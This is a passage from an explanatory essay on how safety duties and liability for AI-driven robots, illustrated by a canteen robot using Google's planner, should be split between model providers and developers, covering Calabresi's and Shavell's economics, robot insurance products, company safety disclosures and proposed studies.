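Another assumption is that the developer never makes the model less safe. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the revised preprint that fine-tuning for performance can weaken earlier safety work. If that happened to the canteen robot, the provider's extra work would achieve less than the game predicts. This is a reason to keep a duty on the developer even if the provider has one.

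In the game, a developer that buys a safer model does not put less effort into safety itself, because every improvement in safety earns the same extra revenue. Real customers may care less about each further improvement. The developer would then do less when the provider did more, which would cancel out some of the provider's improvement but not all of it.

The provider in the basic game has one customer, whereas Google sells its planner to many developers. A rule for every robot in Europe might change how Google trains the planner, but a rule for canteen robots alone would probably have little effect. Laufer and colleagues suggest that competition could also discourage a provider from cutting back on safety, because developers would prefer suppliers that had invested in it. But the canteen developer could identify those suppliers only if providers published results it could compare.

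Nobody has measured how safe these robots would be without the EU's Machinery Regulation, so nobody can say whether the duties it places on the developer are weak in the game's sense. The game also leaves out compensation for people who get hurt. A provider that might have to pay an injured diner has a reason to keep working on safety even if the developer has all the pre-sale duties.

### Who can prevent an accident most cheaply

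The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. That party can compare the cost of prevention with the cost of the injuries, and will prevent an accident when prevention costs less.

Suppose a planner's confusion of knives and spoons causes €200,000 worth of injuries a year across 500 canteen robots. The provider could correct the planner for €50,000, or the developers could rent separate knife detectors for €1,000 per robot, which is €500,000 a year. (These figures are invented.) If the provider were liable, it would correct the planner. If only the developers were liable, paying for the injuries would cost them less than renting the detectors, so the injuries would continue. The developers could jointly pay the provider to correct the planner, but first they would have to discover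 that they shared the problem.

If tables stand too close together, the cheapest fix is for the developer to visit the canteen and ask someone to move one. Calabresi's principle therefore assigns different hazards to different companies, much like the position that divides duties by control.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar division, based on what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The business that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible, but the paper gives three reasons why that business may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep the information confidential, or may not realise it created the risk. The risk may also arise only when several suppliers' components interact.

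Calabresi's principle is hardest to apply when an accident results from an interaction between components, because no single supplier could have prevented it by checking its own component. The developer can often find such a problem most cheaply, since it has the complete robot to test, but someone else may be able to fix it more cheaply.

The EU's Product Liability Directive also covers makers of defective components and software, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, so it is riskier for a provider to leave all the safety work to the developer. But the provider will take this risk seriously only if injured people can trace their injuries to its model, which they often cannot do without good records.

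### When the responsible company cannot pay

Liability works less well when a company has little to lose. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem". Suppose the canteen developer owns assets worth €200,000, and each year there is a 1% chance that its robots will cause an injury costing €2 million. The average cost to society is €20,000 a year, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its own average loss is €2,000. It would not spend €10,000 a year to remove the danger, although doing so would save society an average of €20,000 a year.

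The diner may be able to claim the rest from the provider if the planner was defective, but if the fault lay in the developer's own design, she might have nobody else to claim from.

Shavell also compared liability with safety rules that apply before an accident. Rules work better when a company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a claim. When companies understand their risks better than the regulator does, liability works better. Both conditions apply to the canteen robot, because the developer is small and regulators know little about learned models. That supports using liability and rules together.

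Compulsory insurance is another remedy. The developer in the example would be unlikely to buy full cover by choice, because a fair premium would be €20,000 a year and its own average loss is only €2,000. If the law required cover, and the insurer waived the premium for developers that removed the danger, the developer would spend €10,000 to save €20,000. But if the insurer charged everyone the same, an insured developer would have even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. The insurer therefore has to be able to check whether the developer has removed the danger.

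### What insurers offer

Several Chinese insurers already sell cover for robots. Ping An's covers research and development, production and operation, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market*. A PICC package covers damage to the robot and liability to other people, and includes cybersecurity incidents and injuries caused by delivery robots.

Insurance Business' *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves* reports that China Pacific's "Ji Zhi Bao" policy, launched in 2025, covers property damage and liability from testing through to deployment. Cover during testing is useful because accidents often occur during programming, testing or maintenance, according to OSHA guidance cited in Actuarial Post's *Insuring physical AI*. Staff may have temporarily bypassed the robot's safety devices at those times.

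In Ningbo, China, companies can insure a humanoid robot by the day, week or month, according to the trade publication ReinAsia. The canteen developer could use such a policy for a week's trial. Short policies would also give the insurer a rough record of how much each robot works, which it needs to calculate how often accidents happen.

Insurance policies written for older machines may not cover a learned model's decisions. eHangzhou's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025) quotes Zhou Hua, an insurance scholar, as saying that traditional clauses are poorly suited to risks from robots' autonomous decision-making. Insurance Business quotes advice that brokers get insurers to clarify uncertain wording before a loss occurs. Otherwise, the catering firm might learn only after a diner is injured that its policy covers a broken arm joint but not a mistake in the robot's planning.

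Privacy is another possible gap. zhangxinyue (2025), in an article for the Chinese business site TMTPost, quotes an interviewee who says that most liability insurance covers only physical injury, not privacy leaks. Such a policy would pay if the canteen robot burnt a diner, but not if somebody stole its video of her.

An insurer may also limit where it offers cover. QuikBot and EFGH have introduced real-time insurance for robots in Singapore. In Computer Weekly's *QuikBot and EFGH bring real-time insurance to physical AI*, a spokesman says that QuikBot works in "controlled, permissioned environments where every interaction is tracked", and that the insurance cannot yet extend to driverless vehicles on public roads. A staff canteen falls between these settings, because the caterer controls the room but not the diners.

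If the law made insurance compulsory, insurers could in effect decide which robots may operate. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, compares this to oil tankers, which need insurance to dock at nearly all major oil ports. When tankers carrying Iranian oil lost their cover, Iran's exports plummeted. An insurer that refused to cover robots with untested planners would have similar power over developers. But if insurers withdrew because they could not estimate the risk, they would shut out careful developers along with careless ones.

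### How AI companies behave

There is little direct evidence on whether companies do less when another party has a duty. Widder and Nafus interviewed AI engineers for a study published in 2023, before most of today's robot models existed. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), they found that people took responsibility for the components they directly controlled and could overlook harm elsewhere in the chain. In the canteen example, an engineer who trains the planner might consider a spilled mug the developer's concern.

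In the game, a provider deliberately does less because a rule binds someone else, whereas these engineers may never have thought of the harm as their responsibility. If that is the main problem, a clear list of each company's duties could help a great deal, but if providers are cutting back to save money, the list also needs penalties.

The interviews may apply better to the companies that supply robot models than to those that build robots. Many model engineers come from software, where teams routinely reuse each other's components. Robot integrators have long assessed the complete machine, but a start-up that builds its first robot on a supplied model may have no safety engineer with that background.

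*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what companies disclose about 30 widely used AI agents. The team found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries about safety. Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. The team gave the companies four weeks to correct its entries, and only four companies sent substantive comments.

Nearly all these agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so some developers may have left safety testing to the model's provider, the reverse of what happens in the game. The index doesn't show whether they did, because a company may test its product and keep the results private. Staufer and colleagues also recorded each agent's safety features but not those of the underlying model.

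The 30 agents are chat applications, browser agents and tools for office work, not robots, so their developers have no braking distances to measure or machinery rules to follow. The index is most relevant to the canteen's planner, which is also a general model that calls software tools. The index is a reason to ask the developer for its own test results rather than accept a reference to Google's.

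The closest physical comparison is delivery work, where Laufer and colleagues cite investigations of fatal crashes involving companies that delivered parcels for Amazon. The investigations found that Amazon's strict financial and managerial policies put pressure on these contractors, while Amazon argued that the contractors were responsible for the crashes. A large company can evidently influence safety while a smaller one carries the formal responsibility. But the example does not show whether Amazon would have acted differently if the law had given it more of the duties.

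Google's work on its planner is weak evidence against the prediction that providers cut back. Google's terms make the developer responsible for the robot, yet Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 follows safety instructions better than its predecessor. Google may have made this improvement to attract customers or protect its reputation, and it might have done more if it had been legally responsible for the result.

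### What data would settle the question

Researchers would need to know what each company did before and after a new duty took effect. For the provider, they could measure the hours it spends on safety tests, the number of staff who do this work, and how quickly it corrects reported faults. Test scores alone could be misleading, because if models were improving quickly for other reasons, a provider could halve its safety work while its planner still became better at recognising knives.

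To see whether providers do less safety work once the Machinery Regulation applies in January 2027, researchers could survey that work now and again two years later. But a provider usually sells the same planner in Europe and America, so researchers would have no unaffected planners for comparison. They could make a rough comparison with providers' safety work on products the Regulation doesn't cover, such as chatbots.

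A large buyer could run a cleaner experiment. For example, a catering group with 60 canteens could randomly assign 30 to a contract that bound only the developer and 30 to one that also required the provider to supply test results and investigate incidents. It could then compare how quickly each fault was corrected and how many spills and cuts occurred per 1,000 hours. This would show whether a duty on the provider made the developer test less, but not how the duties affected the planner's training, because all 60 canteens would use the same planner.

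Somebody would also have to record which company could have prevented each accident and which one corrected the fault. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains in which poor records make it hard to trace a failure or find who can repair it. Insurers could collect some of this information with their claims. If they recorded the planner version and the robot's working hours as well as the cost of each injury, researchers could check whether accidents rose after a provider reduced its safety work.
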